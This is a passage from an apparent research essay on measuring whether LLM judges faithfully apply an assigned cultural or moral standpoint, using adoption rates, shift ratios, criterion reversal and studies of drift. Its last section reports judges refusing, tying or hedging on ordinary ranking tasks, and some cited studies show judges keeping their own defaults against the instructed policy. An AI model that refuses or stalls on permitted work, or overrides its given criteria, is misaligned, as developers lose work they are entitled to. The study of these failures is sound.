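People can often give the other side's reasons convincingly. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons on each side of a question about veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit. A writer passed if people on the other side agreed with the writer's imitation at least as much as with reasons from genuine supporters. The researchers found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*,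 American partisans also wrote convincing 100-word imitations of the other party's supporters.

But AI feedback needs correct rankings, and a judge can give a plausible reason for an incorrect one. A fluent model could write a good Confucian case for B, about gratitude and duty, and an equally good one for A, about the reverence that an exhausted daughter can no longer show. Either might convince Confucian readers, even if nine in ten of them would choose B. If the judge picks A, it could pass the test and still put a wrong verdict in the training data. Conversely, a judge whose explanations sound stilted would fail the test but still be good for training if its choices matched the pool's.

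In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), people in Finland tried to tell a language model from a human in conversation. They were right at the end of 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which is about what guessing would produce. The evidence is indirect because they were looking for a machine rather than an unbeliever, but it suggests that sounding local is easier for a model than finding the errors in *JuICE*.

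Real believers can also fail to pass as believers. Econlib (2013) describes a 1972 experiment in which American students wrote statements that a typical supporter ("hawk") or opponent ("dove") of the Vietnam War would endorse. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 hawk statements written by doves as too extreme, but also 11 of 40 written by other hawks. A pass mark therefore has to allow for how often members of a group reject each other's statements.

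The test works better for checking a judge's explanations, particularly for exaggeration, than for measuring its verdicts. Believers should do the rating rather than language models, because language-model judges in a Singapore study agreed only weakly with people on how authentic a persona was. To test verdicts, the developer can keep Caplan's idea but drop the essays, and check whether the judge agrees with believers as often as believers agree with each other.

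### Who can speak for a tradition?

A critic could object that no pool can represent a whole tradition, and that by choosing one the developer decides who counts as a real Confucian. The studies above partly support this objection. Ayad and colleagues acknowledge that using countries as proxies for cultures may hide differences of class, religion and ethnicity. In *JuICE*, 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men, and eight of the ten South Koreans were 24 or younger. Their verdicts may be sound, but most of the annotators were young, and many were recruited through universities.

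The usual reply is to report results for each pool separately and say who was in it. If a judge matches scholars on 85% of pairs and lay members on 60%, the developer can see from the separate figures whose values the judge is applying. The average, 72.5%, describes neither group. VOIR DIRE, a study discussed in the next part, on drift, has separate US and Chinese pools.

Separate pools don't fully answer the objection, because critics can always ask for a further split by sect, region or generation. Each split leaves fewer people per pool and makes the results noisier. Recruitment matters too, since volunteers from a crowdwork site don't meet Coyne's condition of random or representative selection.

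The choice is harder to avoid in training, because each pair needs a single verdict. If the pools disagree about the care home, the developer can leave the pair out or pick one pool and name it in the standpoint's label. Using "Lay Confucians in Taipei" instead of "Confucians", for example, makes the claim narrow enough for the developer to check.

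## Scoring fidelity, with a worked example

Once a developer has chosen a pool, such as lay Confucians in Taipei, they can measure how often the judge and the pool choose the same answer in a pair. This score can be high even if the judge ignores the Confucian standpoint, because one answer is often better by anyone's values. To find out what the standpoint changed, the developer has to run the same judge with and without it and compare its choices on the pairs where Confucian values and the judge's default values favor different answers.

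### Running the comparison

The procedure and measures below are working definitions, not an established standard, though published studies use versions of several of them.

1. Collect the pool's verdicts on every pair, and record how many members chose each answer as well as which answer won.
2. Run the judge on the same pairs without the standpoint, changing nothing else in the prompt.
3. Run it again with the standpoint.
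4. Repeat both runs with the two answers in the opposite order. If the judge's choice changes with the order, count that pair as a tie.
5. Repeat all of these runs at least once, to find out how often the judge disagrees with itself.
6. Pick out the conflict pairs, where the pool's majority and the judge without a standpoint chose different answers. Leave out any pair that split the pool almost evenly, since a few different members would have changed the winner.

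Testing only one answer order can be badly misleading. When Pan and colleagues swapped the answers in TradeoffBench, Mistral Small 24B named a winner in 119 conflicts in one order and 129 in the other, but never in the same conflict both times. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines both orders with three versions of the rubric and five judges, which gives 30 judgments per item.

Repeat runs are necessary even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should remove randomness from a model's output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran seven judges twice at that setting on five benchmarks. Between the two runs, 64% to 98% of scores were identical, depending on the judge and benchmark.

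The researchers tested whether judges follow the meaning of a rating scale or just favour certain numbers. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and converted the scores back afterwards. On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own ratings 97.7% of the time when the scale was unchanged, and gpt-5.4 did so 86.2% of the time. When the scale was reversed, 80.8% of Gemma-4-31B's ratings and 81.9% of gpt-5.4's matched those they gave under the original scale. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and about 4 for gpt-5.4.

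The same subtraction works for a standpoint. Suppose the judge has 50 conflict pairs, and a second run without the standpoint sides with the pool on 6 of them only because the judge's verdicts vary between runs. Then about 6 of the verdicts that the standpoint seems to have changed could be noise. A developer can avoid most of this noise by keeping only conflict pairs on which the judge without a standpoint gave the same answer every time, but this removes the closest calls.

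### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose a developer tests a Confucian judge on 200 pairs about family life. Without the standpoint, the judge matches the pool on 150 of them, so the other 50 are conflict pairs. With the standpoint, it matches the pool on 147 of the original 150 and on 20 of the conflict pairs. It keeps its default choice on 22 of the conflict pairs, and the remaining 8 are ties.

| Pairs | Matches without the standpoint | Matches with the standpoint |
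|---|---|---|
| 150 on which the pool and the default judge agree | 150 | 147 |
| 50 conflict pairs | 0 | 20 |
| All 200 | 150 (75%) | 167 (83.5%) |

The judge's overall agreement is 83.5%, but it was already 75% with no mention of Confucianism. Its adoption rate, the share of conflict pairs on which it agrees with the pool, is only 20/50, or 40%. So the judge fails on most of the pairs that the standpoint was supposed to change.

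Overall agreement also depends on how many conflict pairs the developer happened to include. If *q* is the share of conflict pairs, *a* is the adoption rate, and *r* is the share of the remaining pairs on which the judge still matches the pool, then:

overall agreement = (1 − *q*)*r* + *qa*

In the example, this is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.835. If only a tenth of the pairs were conflict pairs, the same judge would score 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.922 without being any more faithful. A shortage of conflict pairs may also partly explain why GPT-4 did as well on PRISM with one trait as with a full profile.

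The developer keeps both ties and refusals in the denominator. Leaving out ties would raise the adoption rate to 20/42, or 48%, and a judge could then improve its score by declaring a tie whenever its defaults and the standpoint disagreed.

Fifty pairs is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 50 runs from about 28% to 54%, so another judge with an adoption rate of 50% might not be better. Adding ordinary pairs wouldn't help, because only conflict pairs count towards this rate. With 200 conflict pairs, the interval would narrow to about 7 points either way.

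Adding the standpoint also made the judge get 3 pairs wrong that it used to get right. Perhaps it chose a rude answer because the answer mentioned ancestors. Three in 150 is not many, but unrequested changes can be much larger in other tasks. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) asked models to rewrite texts to be, for example, more formal or harder to read, and measured how much the texts changed in ways nobody had requested. For Llama-3.3-70B, which did best among the Llama models, the median size of the unrequested change was 0.72 of the total change. That figure doesn't apply to judges, because rewriting a text gives a model many more ways to go wrong than choosing between two answers. But the possibility of unrequested changes is why the developer should keep the ordinary pairs in the test and report them separately.

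### How far the scores move

An adoption rate counts choices, so it can't show whether a judge went too far. For a judge that scores one answer at a time, the developer can use the shift ratio:

shift ratio = (*c* − *d*) / (*t* − *d*)

Here *d* is the judge's mean score without the standpoint (the default), *t* is the pool's mean score (the target), and *c* is the judge's mean score with the standpoint (conditioned). Suppose the answers all put autonomy first, like answer A in the care-home pair, and the scale runs from 1 to 5. The judge's mean without the standpoint is 3.4, and the Confucian pool's mean is 2.0. If the standpoint lowers the judge's mean to 2.7, the ratio is −0.7/−1.4 = 0.5, so the judge has moved half the distance to the target. If the mean falls to 1.4, the ratio is −2.0/−1.4 = 1.43. The judge then scores these answers lower than the Confucian pool does, which is a possible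 sign of caricature.

Chang and colleagues use a closely related measure they call miscalibration, which divides the remaining error in the requested direction by the size of the requested change. For a single score, this equals the distance between the shift ratio and 1, so the two judges above would get 0.5 and 0.43. Unlike miscalibration, the shift ratio shows whether the judge undershot or overshot.

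The ratio becomes useless when the pool and the default judge nearly agree. With a default of 2.1 and a target of 2.0, a judge that averages 1.8 gets a ratio of 3, although it is only 0.2 points from the pool. A developer should compute the ratio only when the gap between *d* and *t* is at least a set minimum.

A more serious problem is that a correct mean can hide wrong verdicts. Here are five answers with the same means for the default and the pool as before:

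| Answer | Pool | Judge without the standpoint | Judge with the standpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The shift ratio is exactly 1, yet the judge with the standpoint misses the pool's score by 2 points on four of the five answers. Its average error is 1.6 points, which is worse than the 1.4 it had without a standpoint. It also reverses the pool's ranking of each of the first two answers against each of the last two. If a developer used these scores as rewards, the model in training would learn to write the answers that Confucians like least. So the shift ratio should be reported with a measure that compares the judge and the pool answer by answer, such as the average error or the correlation between their rankings.

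The scores may depend on how the scale is numbered, as the reversed scale showed. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring everything once in each direction and averaging the two scores, which requires one extra run.

Testing a single standpoint can also miss that a judge moves easily towards some values and hardly at all towards others. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) makes this case for moral choices, and adds that a one-way test can't show whether a prompt sometimes backfires. Studies of the values models themselves express are indirect evidence about judges, and they differ on how common the problem is. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), Phi-4 and Claude-4 barely moved on benevolence and universalism, even when the prompt pushed strongly against those values. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*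 (2026), models moved both ways, with a value scoring 1.68 on average when the prompt argued for it and −0.78 when the prompt argued the opposite side. A Confucian test should therefore come with a liberal individualist test on the same pairs.

### Reversing the criterion

All of these measures require verdicts from people. A cheaper test that doesn't require them is to reverse the criterion and check whether the judge's verdict also reverses. A judge that chooses answer B when the prompt puts duty to parents first should choose answer A when the prompt puts personal choice first.

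*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether a chatbot's answer satisfied or violated a criterion. Mistral-7B then rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and the judge graded the same answer again. The same judge reversed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama.

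In nearly all the failures, the judge gave a verdict of "violated" under both versions of the criterion. This happened in 824 cases for Gemma's answers and 646 for Llama's, while the judge gave "satisfied" under both versions in only 8 and 31 cases, respectively. At face value, the failures suggest that the judge mostly ignored the content of the criterion, but an answer can violate both versions if it doesn't address the point. Suppose the original criterion requires the answer to recommend a blood test, and the reversed one requires it to advise against a blood test. An answer that never mentions blood tests fails both, and the judge is right not to change its verdict. This can't happen if the reversed criterion only requires the answer *not* to recommend a blood test, since every answer then satisfies exactly one version. The number of failures that silence can explain therefore depends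 on how Mistral-7B worded its reversals.

Faulty reversals may also explain some of the failures, because Mistral-7B is a small model. The researchers inspected the pairs of criteria by hand, so faulty reversals are unlikely to account for most of the failures, but the researchers don't report how many faulty reversals they found.

The judge may also just be weak. In a companion test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the original criterion and had Mistral-7B write one answer that satisfied it and one that violated it. The judge classified both answers correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Coin tosses would get both right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in 25%, so the judge was not far above chance even with ordinary criteria. Its failure to follow reversed criteria is therefore weak evidence that it was applying its own values instead.

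Some reversed criteria are absurd. If the original asks whether the chatbot told a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, the reversal rewards an answer that could kill someone. A judge might treat such an instruction as a mistake, and a developer might want it to. This objection is weaker for values that people actually hold. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, give the example of questions about alcohol, which are acceptable in most places but count as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries. They tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by changing the safety policy in the prompt and counting how often the verdict changed. They also measured accuracy under the new policy, since a changed verdict can still be wrong. The judges mostly kept applying their own standard of safety. That makes it hard to attribute the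 HealthBench result entirely to silence and absurd criteria, although safety is a special case because developers train models so heavily on it.

A judge can also want no change in the rule and still misread it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, kept the meaning of each criterion fixed and changed only its wording, for instance from a positive statement to a double negative. Six low-cost models judged Korean conversations between a helper and a person seeking support, and gave different verdicts on the two wordings in 12% of cases with English criteria and 14% with Korean ones. In one case, the criterion was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, and then ruled that this violated the criterion. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that the researchers ran with reasoning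 on, never changed its verdict between the English versions on the short test cases, and did so in 3.5% of cases with the Korean ones. (Claude also wrote all the test materials, which may have helped.)

Reversing a standpoint by adding "not" partly tests whether the judge can handle negation. A developer testing a standpoint should instead write both versions as positive statements, such as "A good answer puts duty to parents first" and "A good answer puts personal choice first". Adding a reworded version with the same meaning shows how many verdicts change because of the wording alone. The answers in each pair should clearly differ on the value in question. Asking the judge to choose between two such answers also avoids the problem of silence.

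A judge would get a perfect result, reversing every verdict, if it rewarded the most extreme self-sacrifice under one criterion and the most extreme selfishness under the other. Criterion reversal can therefore detect a judge that doesn't respond to the standpoint, but checking whether a judge responds correctly requires a pool.

### Sounding like the standpoint

A judge's explanations may change more than its verdicts do. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured this gap in role-play, so their evidence about judges is indirect. They gave models personas such as Lord Voldemort, Stalin and Marie Curie, and scored the replies on two scales from 0 to 1. Persona-Adoption Depth measures how firmly the model claims to be the character, for example when a user asks it to step out of any role and say who it is. Value Drift measures how far the persona changes its behaviour on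 prompts that involve values. (This is nearly the opposite of drift in a value-conditioned judge.)

GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for depth and 0.64 for Value Drift when a prompt told it to be Voldemort and answer every question in character. When the prompt said only "You are Lord Voldemort", it scored 0.85 for depth and 0.18 for Value Drift. When the researchers used 32 biographical examples instead of an instruction, the model introduced itself as Voldemort and then refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. The name alone changed how the model described itself, but its behaviour changed much more when the prompt told it to answer in character. A bare label such as "Confucian" might likewise change how a judge explains its choice without changing the choice.

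Neither scale measures fidelity. Value Drift mostly counts harmful answers, so the Marie Curie persona scored close to zero even when the model adopted it deeply, and a Confucian persona probably would too. The scores also depend on question wording. On one item about whether Voldemort's claims to knowledge carried over into modern subjects, a leading question gave 0.94 and an open one gave 0.55. Berczi and colleagues used the open versions for their main results, though most of these results used only eight samples per prompt. For a value-conditioned judge, the adoption rate serves the same purpose as Value Drift does here, and has the advantage that the pool defines which changes are correct.

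### The setting of the test

The default verdicts that determine the conflict pairs may change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. They asked each question on its own, and then as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a vlog script. None of these tasks told the model to adopt anyone's values.

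For Llama-3.3-70B, the task significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 (10%) and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). The significance threshold was 5%, so the temperature result is about what chance alone would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, with significant changes in 33 of 60 comparisons.

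A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a given region, receiving money or preventing a nuclear war. The overall rankings hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average across the models, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, so the high correlation again hid many individual changes. Trhlik and colleagues also found that, in the country experiment, asking the question on its own moved all five models towards richer countries compared with each model's average across the tasks, so it was not a neutral baseline.

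The models in this study were making their own choices, not applying someone else's values, and a clear standpoint might make a judge less sensitive to the task. But a judge without a standpoint is in much the same position as these models, and its verdicts determine which pairs count as conflict pairs and the value of *d* in the shift ratio. A developer who plans to use the judge to grade advice columns should therefore measure its defaults on advice columns, with the same prompt, and identify the conflict pairs again if the material or the prompt changes.

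## Drift back to the judge's default values

In the example with 200 pairs, the Confucian judge kept its default choice on 22 of the 50 conflict pairs. Studies of real models also find this drift, but it is rarely complete. Assigning a standpoint usually moves the verdicts in the right direction, but not far enough. Part of the shortfall comes from how judges use rating scales, which has little to do with values.

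### Rating images for two cultures

In *Jury Duty*, the most detailed study of drift in judges, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built VOIR DIRE, a benchmark of 626 images, each with a question that asks for a rating from 1 to 5. Half the images show American food, clothes or buildings, and half show Chinese ones. The researchers chose questions that people from the two cultures might answer differently. For example, convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans, but fresh and reliable meals to many people in mainland China.

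Five American and five Chinese annotators rated the images. Annotators within each pool agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The correlation between the two pools was −0.12, so images that the Americans rated highly tended to get very slightly lower ratings from the Chinese annotators. A judge can't match both pools at once, so these images are a good test of whether a persona changes which pool the judge matches.

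The six judges were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from American developers, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Each rated every image under ten prompts. Two prompts, one in English and one in Chinese, assigned no standpoint. The other eight covered every combination of an American or Chinese persona, a basic or more detailed description, and English or Chinese wording.

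The judges failed in two ways. First, they seldom gave low ratings. Depending on the model, 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. The US pool rated 213 of the images 2 or lower, but only 10% to 24% of the judges' ratings of those images were that low. The strongest American persona raised the share to between 22% and 27%, so about three quarters of the ratings were still 3 or higher.

Second, the judges' ratings were closer to those of the pool whose country matched the images. On Chinese images, they differed by an average of 0.94 points from the Chinese pool's ratings and 1.83 from the US pool's. On American images, they were only slightly closer to the US pool's ratings, differing by 0.87 points from those and 1.10 from the Chinese pool's.

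Lee and colleagues placed each judge on a scale from −1 (the Chinese pool's rating) to +1 (the US pool's rating). A faithful judge with an American persona would score +1. On Chinese images, judges with an American persona averaged −0.20, 40% of the way from the Chinese rating to the American one. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching +0.13. The personas moved all six judges in the right direction, but five moved further towards the Chinese pool with a Chinese persona than towards the US pool with an American one.

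Example ratings made the lean worse. Before each image, the researchers showed the judge five others with a pool's ratings, one for each point on the scale, so that it saw what a 1 and a 2 looked like. On Chinese images, low ratings became no more common, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. With an American persona, the average position fell from −0.20 to between −0.30 and −0.37. It made almost no difference whether the examples came from American or Chinese annotators, so the judges apparently weren't picking up either pool's taste from them. (Five images may be too few to convey a taste in food, clothes and buildings.)

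### Generosity or values?

A judge with no cultural preference that rates nearly everything highly would produce much the same pattern. Suppose Americans rate a convenience-store meal 1.5, Chinese annotators rate it 4, and the judge gives nearly everything a 4. The judge's rating will match the Chinese annotators', but it would have matched the Americans' if they had been the ones who liked the meal.

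Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. They selected images on which the pools disagreed, so the direction of the lean depends on which pool was more permissive, and on Chinese images that was usually the Chinese pool. Models from both countries came closer to the Chinese pool on Chinese images, and the developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points, so the result is not a simple case of Western defaults. On average, the judges rated American images only 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones, whereas the US pool rated them 2.20 points higher and the Chinese pool 0.85 points lower, so the result does not show that the judges hold Chinese values either.

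The researchers argue that generosity can't explain the whole lean, because the lean persisted under the American personas. But those personas hardly reduced the generosity, so it could still explain the whole lean. The researchers also point out that the closest any judge came to the US pool on Chinese images was 1.26 points, compared with 0.96 for the Chinese pool on American images. But the two pools were 2.16 points apart on Chinese images and only 1.38 apart on American ones. As a share of that distance, the error is larger for the Chinese pool (70%) than for the US pool (58%).

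The correlations are better evidence, because a judge can't change a correlation by adding a constant to every score or compressing the whole scale evenly. All six judges' ratings correlated more strongly with the Chinese pool's ratings than with the US pool's. However, compressing only the bottom of the scale can change a correlation, and these judges did roughly that. Asking them to choose between two images would have been a cleaner test.

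The study has other limits. All ten annotators were between 24 and 30 and knew both cultures well. An image generator made all the pictures. In a check with 60 real photographs, the judges leaned towards the Chinese pool on Chinese subjects by 0.18 points, compared with 0.44 for the matching generated images. Rating a meal or an outfit is also very different from judging moral advice.

But a compressed scale would make a value-conditioned judge less accurate on any subject. In the shift-ratio example, the Confucian pool rated autonomy-first answers 2.0 on average. A judge that rarely scores below 3 can't match that average, however accurately it models Confucian values.

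### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

A vote has no scale to compress, and researchers can check a predicted vote against the real one. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four models predict 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. They prompted the model to act as a specific member and gave it the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. They also included speeches about the proposal, without the speakers' names or parties. The model then voted for or against the proposal or abstained. The models were role-playing, so the study is indirect evidence about judges.

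With no persona, Llama 3.1 70B supported 43 of the 47 proposals, and voted most like the centre-left S&D group and the liberal Renew group. The table compares the model's predictions when it was given personas with the results of always predicting a vote in favour, which is close to the model's default. The scores are weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each kind of vote, weighted by how common that vote was.

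| Group | Always voting in favour | Llama 3.1 70B with personas |
|---|---|---|
| S&D (centre-left) | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.867 |
| EPP (centre-right) | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| GUE/NGL (far left) | 0.521 | 0.711 |
| ECR (conservative right) | 0.283 | 0.592 |
| ID (far right) | 0.135 | 0.529 |
| All members | 0.666 | 0.793 |

The overall score of 0.793 combines two very different results. For S&D and Renew, the personas added almost nothing, because the default already voted as those groups did. The personas had their largest effect on ECR and ID, the groups furthest from the default, but predictions for those groups were still the least accurate. Measuring the adoption rate separately would reveal this pattern in a judge.

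Some of the remaining errors are not drift. The model wrongly predicted that ECR would back rules on the energy performance of buildings and on fluorinated gases, which are errors in the direction of its default values. But it also predicted that ID would oppose the Artificial Intelligence Act and limits on ozone-depleting substances, both of which ID supported, so on those votes it overestimated the group's opposition. The model also almost never predicted an abstention, although ID abstained as a group more often than any other group.

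A model's default votes may partly reflect a tendency to agree. About two thirds of the speeches supported the proposal, so Kreutner and colleagues had a model rewrite every speech to argue the opposite. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B then supported 32 proposals instead of 43, while both Qwen models' votes didn't change. The speeches therefore explain some, but not all, of Llama's tendency to vote in favour.

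When the researchers added personas to the test with rewritten speeches, simulated politicians from S&D, Renew and the Greens mostly kept their votes, while those from the far left and the right switched much more often. The researchers take this as a sign that models are more easily moved from a position that differs from their defaults, although the new speeches may also have differed in style and length. A judge could have the same weakness, and the answers it compares are often persuasive. A well-argued case for the care home might sway a judge applying Confucian values more easily than a case for filial duty would sway one applying liberal values.

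### Resistance in one direction

Some models will adopt almost any position given in a prompt, while others resist particular ones. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* with 144 scenarios in which a government restricts people's rights. In one, security forces detain people for long periods without charge after a rise in threats. The researchers asked eleven models whether the government's action was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 scored their written answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

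The models answered the questions again under two opposed system prompts. One made the model a "staunch defender of individual rights" and the other a "staunch defender of government authority". In English, the models' average scores under the two prompts differed by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4.

Gemma 3 27B moved furthest, from an average of 2.27 with no system prompt to close to 5.0 when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, averaging only 2.4 under the same instruction. Its average in English with no system prompt was 2.07 on a parallel set of scenarios based on the European Convention on Human Rights, so the authority prompt seems to have had little effect. The study charts the other models' shifts but doesn't give the numbers.

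Claude therefore resisted approving limits on rights, mainly in English. Its answers under the two prompts differed much more in Romanian and Chinese. Samway and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training was most extensive in English and carried over less well to other languages.

These figures measure how far each model moved, but they can't show how faithfully it applied the values, because the study had no reference pool of people who believe in strong government. Such people don't necessarily approve of every detention without charge, so Gemma's near-perfect 5.0 could well exaggerate their views. Claude's 2.4 looks like drift, but many developers would want a model to resist in this case. The study does show that the same sentence can produce almost complete compliance in one model and very little in another. A developer who changes the judge's underlying model, or the language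 of its prompt, can't assume that an earlier adoption rate still holds.

### Personas that fade over a conversation

Drift can also mean that a persona fades as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?* (December 2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues reported this in seven models from four families. They assigned each model eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in others.

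As the conversations went on, the models' style, consistency and knowledge of the character all declined, especially when the user asked for ordinary help. The models drifted toward their default behavior rather than becoming erratic. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved closer to those of the same model with no persona, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the character's replies from ordinary ones fell by 41%. Larger models declined less, but even the largest declined measurably.

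This fading hardly matters for most judges, because a judge that receives each pair in a fresh prompt is always at the start of its conversation, where the personas in this study were strongest. VOIR DIRE and the European Parliament study also used separate prompts, and their models still fell short, so fading can't explain those results. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated agents with value profiles from the World Values Survey. Many agents failed to express the assigned values at the outset, and this was a bigger problem than losing them later.

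Fading could matter if a developer has the judge grade hundreds of pairs in one conversation to save money. The characters faded faster during tasks, and grading is a task. The researchers didn't test judges, but they suggest that accumulating text dilutes the persona's description. If so, a very long pair of answers might have a similar effect. A simple precaution is to start a new conversation for every pair and repeat the standpoint each time.

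In the first round, models with a persona followed general instructions less well than the same models without one. Giving a judge a standpoint might therefore also make it slightly worse at ordinary grading, which is another reason to report results for the pairs that aren't in conflict.

### What causes drift?

Researchers have offered three explanations for why models fail to fully apply an assigned standpoint: the description leaves too much out, the model has fixed habits in using a rating scale, or post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, has made it less responsive to such instructions. Each explanation implies a different remedy, so evidence about which remedies work can partly distinguish them.

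Adding detail to the descriptions did not reliably reduce the drift, although it should have if thin descriptions were the cause. In VOIR DIRE, longer personas changed the results by only about 0.02. In the parliamentary study, Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly lower with a summary of the politician's Wikipedia article (0.779) than with the short list of attributes (0.793). For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, adding only the national party to the politician's name raised the score from 0.681 to 0.722, and the full list added only 0.006 more.

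These were weak tests of the explanation, however. The longer American persona in VOIR DIRE gave an age range, a language and a few social media apps. It included nothing about what Americans think of convenience-store food, and it left out the basic persona's instruction to draw on American values. The results show that biographical detail is a poor substitute for the relevant priority, but not that stating the priority would fail. Yuan and colleagues found that stating it reversed most choices in the more responsive models.

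There is good evidence that judges have habits in how they use rating scales even when they are given no persona. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The judges often gave the chosen answers more than 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones only slightly less. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the chosen answer strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes a different habit, in which judges cluster their scores near the centre and avoid both extremes.

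Judges' default habits don't always make them lenient. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges scored essays too low, and by a wider margin the better the essay was. Gemini was 0.59 levels too low on the weakest essays and 1.09 too low on the best, so adding a constant to every score would not correct the error. The HealthBench judge in the criterion-reversal test also leaned towards the negative verdict.

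A model's habits in using a rating scale can produce results that look like drift, as they partly do in VOIR DIRE, but they can't be the only cause of such results. The models in the parliamentary study had no scale to compress, and they still did worst on the groups furthest from their default. A habit of saying yes would also hurt predictions for those groups, but Llama 3.1 70B supported 32 of 47 proposals when most of the speeches opposed them. In the human-rights study, the models answered in words, so a fixed way of using numbers doesn't explain why Claude resisted the authority prompt in English but much less in Chinese.

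Post-training is a better explanation for Claude's resistance, since developers train models directly on how to respond to harmful requests. More generally, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that models lost more steerability, the ability to follow a perspective given in the prompt, under stronger training pressure. It also cites an earlier finding that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks. One likely reason is that post-training makes a model's responses less varied, which leaves fewer alternatives for a prompted perspective to elicit.

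*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared several base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular trait. Post-training could therefore make a judge better at applying one standpoint and worse at applying another.

The kind of post-training may matter as well. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested checkpoints of the OLMo 3 model family from successive stages of training. Over the later stages, steerability fell from 1.8 to 0.3 in the ordinary assistant, while in the reasoning model it dropped from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4. These effects are small, and the study steered the models by altering their internal representations instead of changing the prompt, so the result may not carry over to judges.

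A developer can test these explanations on their own judge. If the judge drifts when it scores answers one at a time but not when it chooses between two, the scale is probably the cause. If replacing "Judge as a Confucian would" with "Duty to parents outweighs personal choice" in the prompt stops the drift, the original description had too little detail. If neither change helps, post-training is the more likely cause, which the developer can check by running the same pairs on the base model. This doesn't always work, because a base model may not follow the judge's instructions well enough to give a usable verdict. The base version of OLMo 3 scored zero for steerability in *AntiPaSTO*, possibly for that reason.

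## Refusal and hedging

In the example with 200 pairs, the Confucian judge tied on 8 of the 50 conflict pairs. The developer can't learn from a tie which answer Confucians would prefer, but a tie doesn't count as drift because the judge hasn't chosen its default answer. A judge can also refuse openly, give both answers a middle score, or write an even-handed rationale and then choose its default answer.

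### Detecting each form

| Form | What the judge might write about the care-home pair | What the developer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't rank these, because family decisions are personal." | Whether the output contains a verdict at all |
| Tie | "Both answers have merit. Tie." | Whether the pool is also divided on this pair |
| Middle score | 3 out of 5 for each answer | Whether 3s become more common once the judge has a standpoint |
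| Two-sided rationale, default verdict | "B honours the mother, but A respects the user's freedom. A." | Whether the verdict matches the pool's, however balanced the rationale is |

The easiest way to find open refusals is to search for stock phrases. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) counted a reply as a refusal if it began with words like "I'm sorry", "as an AI" or "I cannot". The search in *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024) also included "don't". With a judge that reasons before its verdict, this could count ordinary reasoning as refusal, as in "I don't think A respects the mother".

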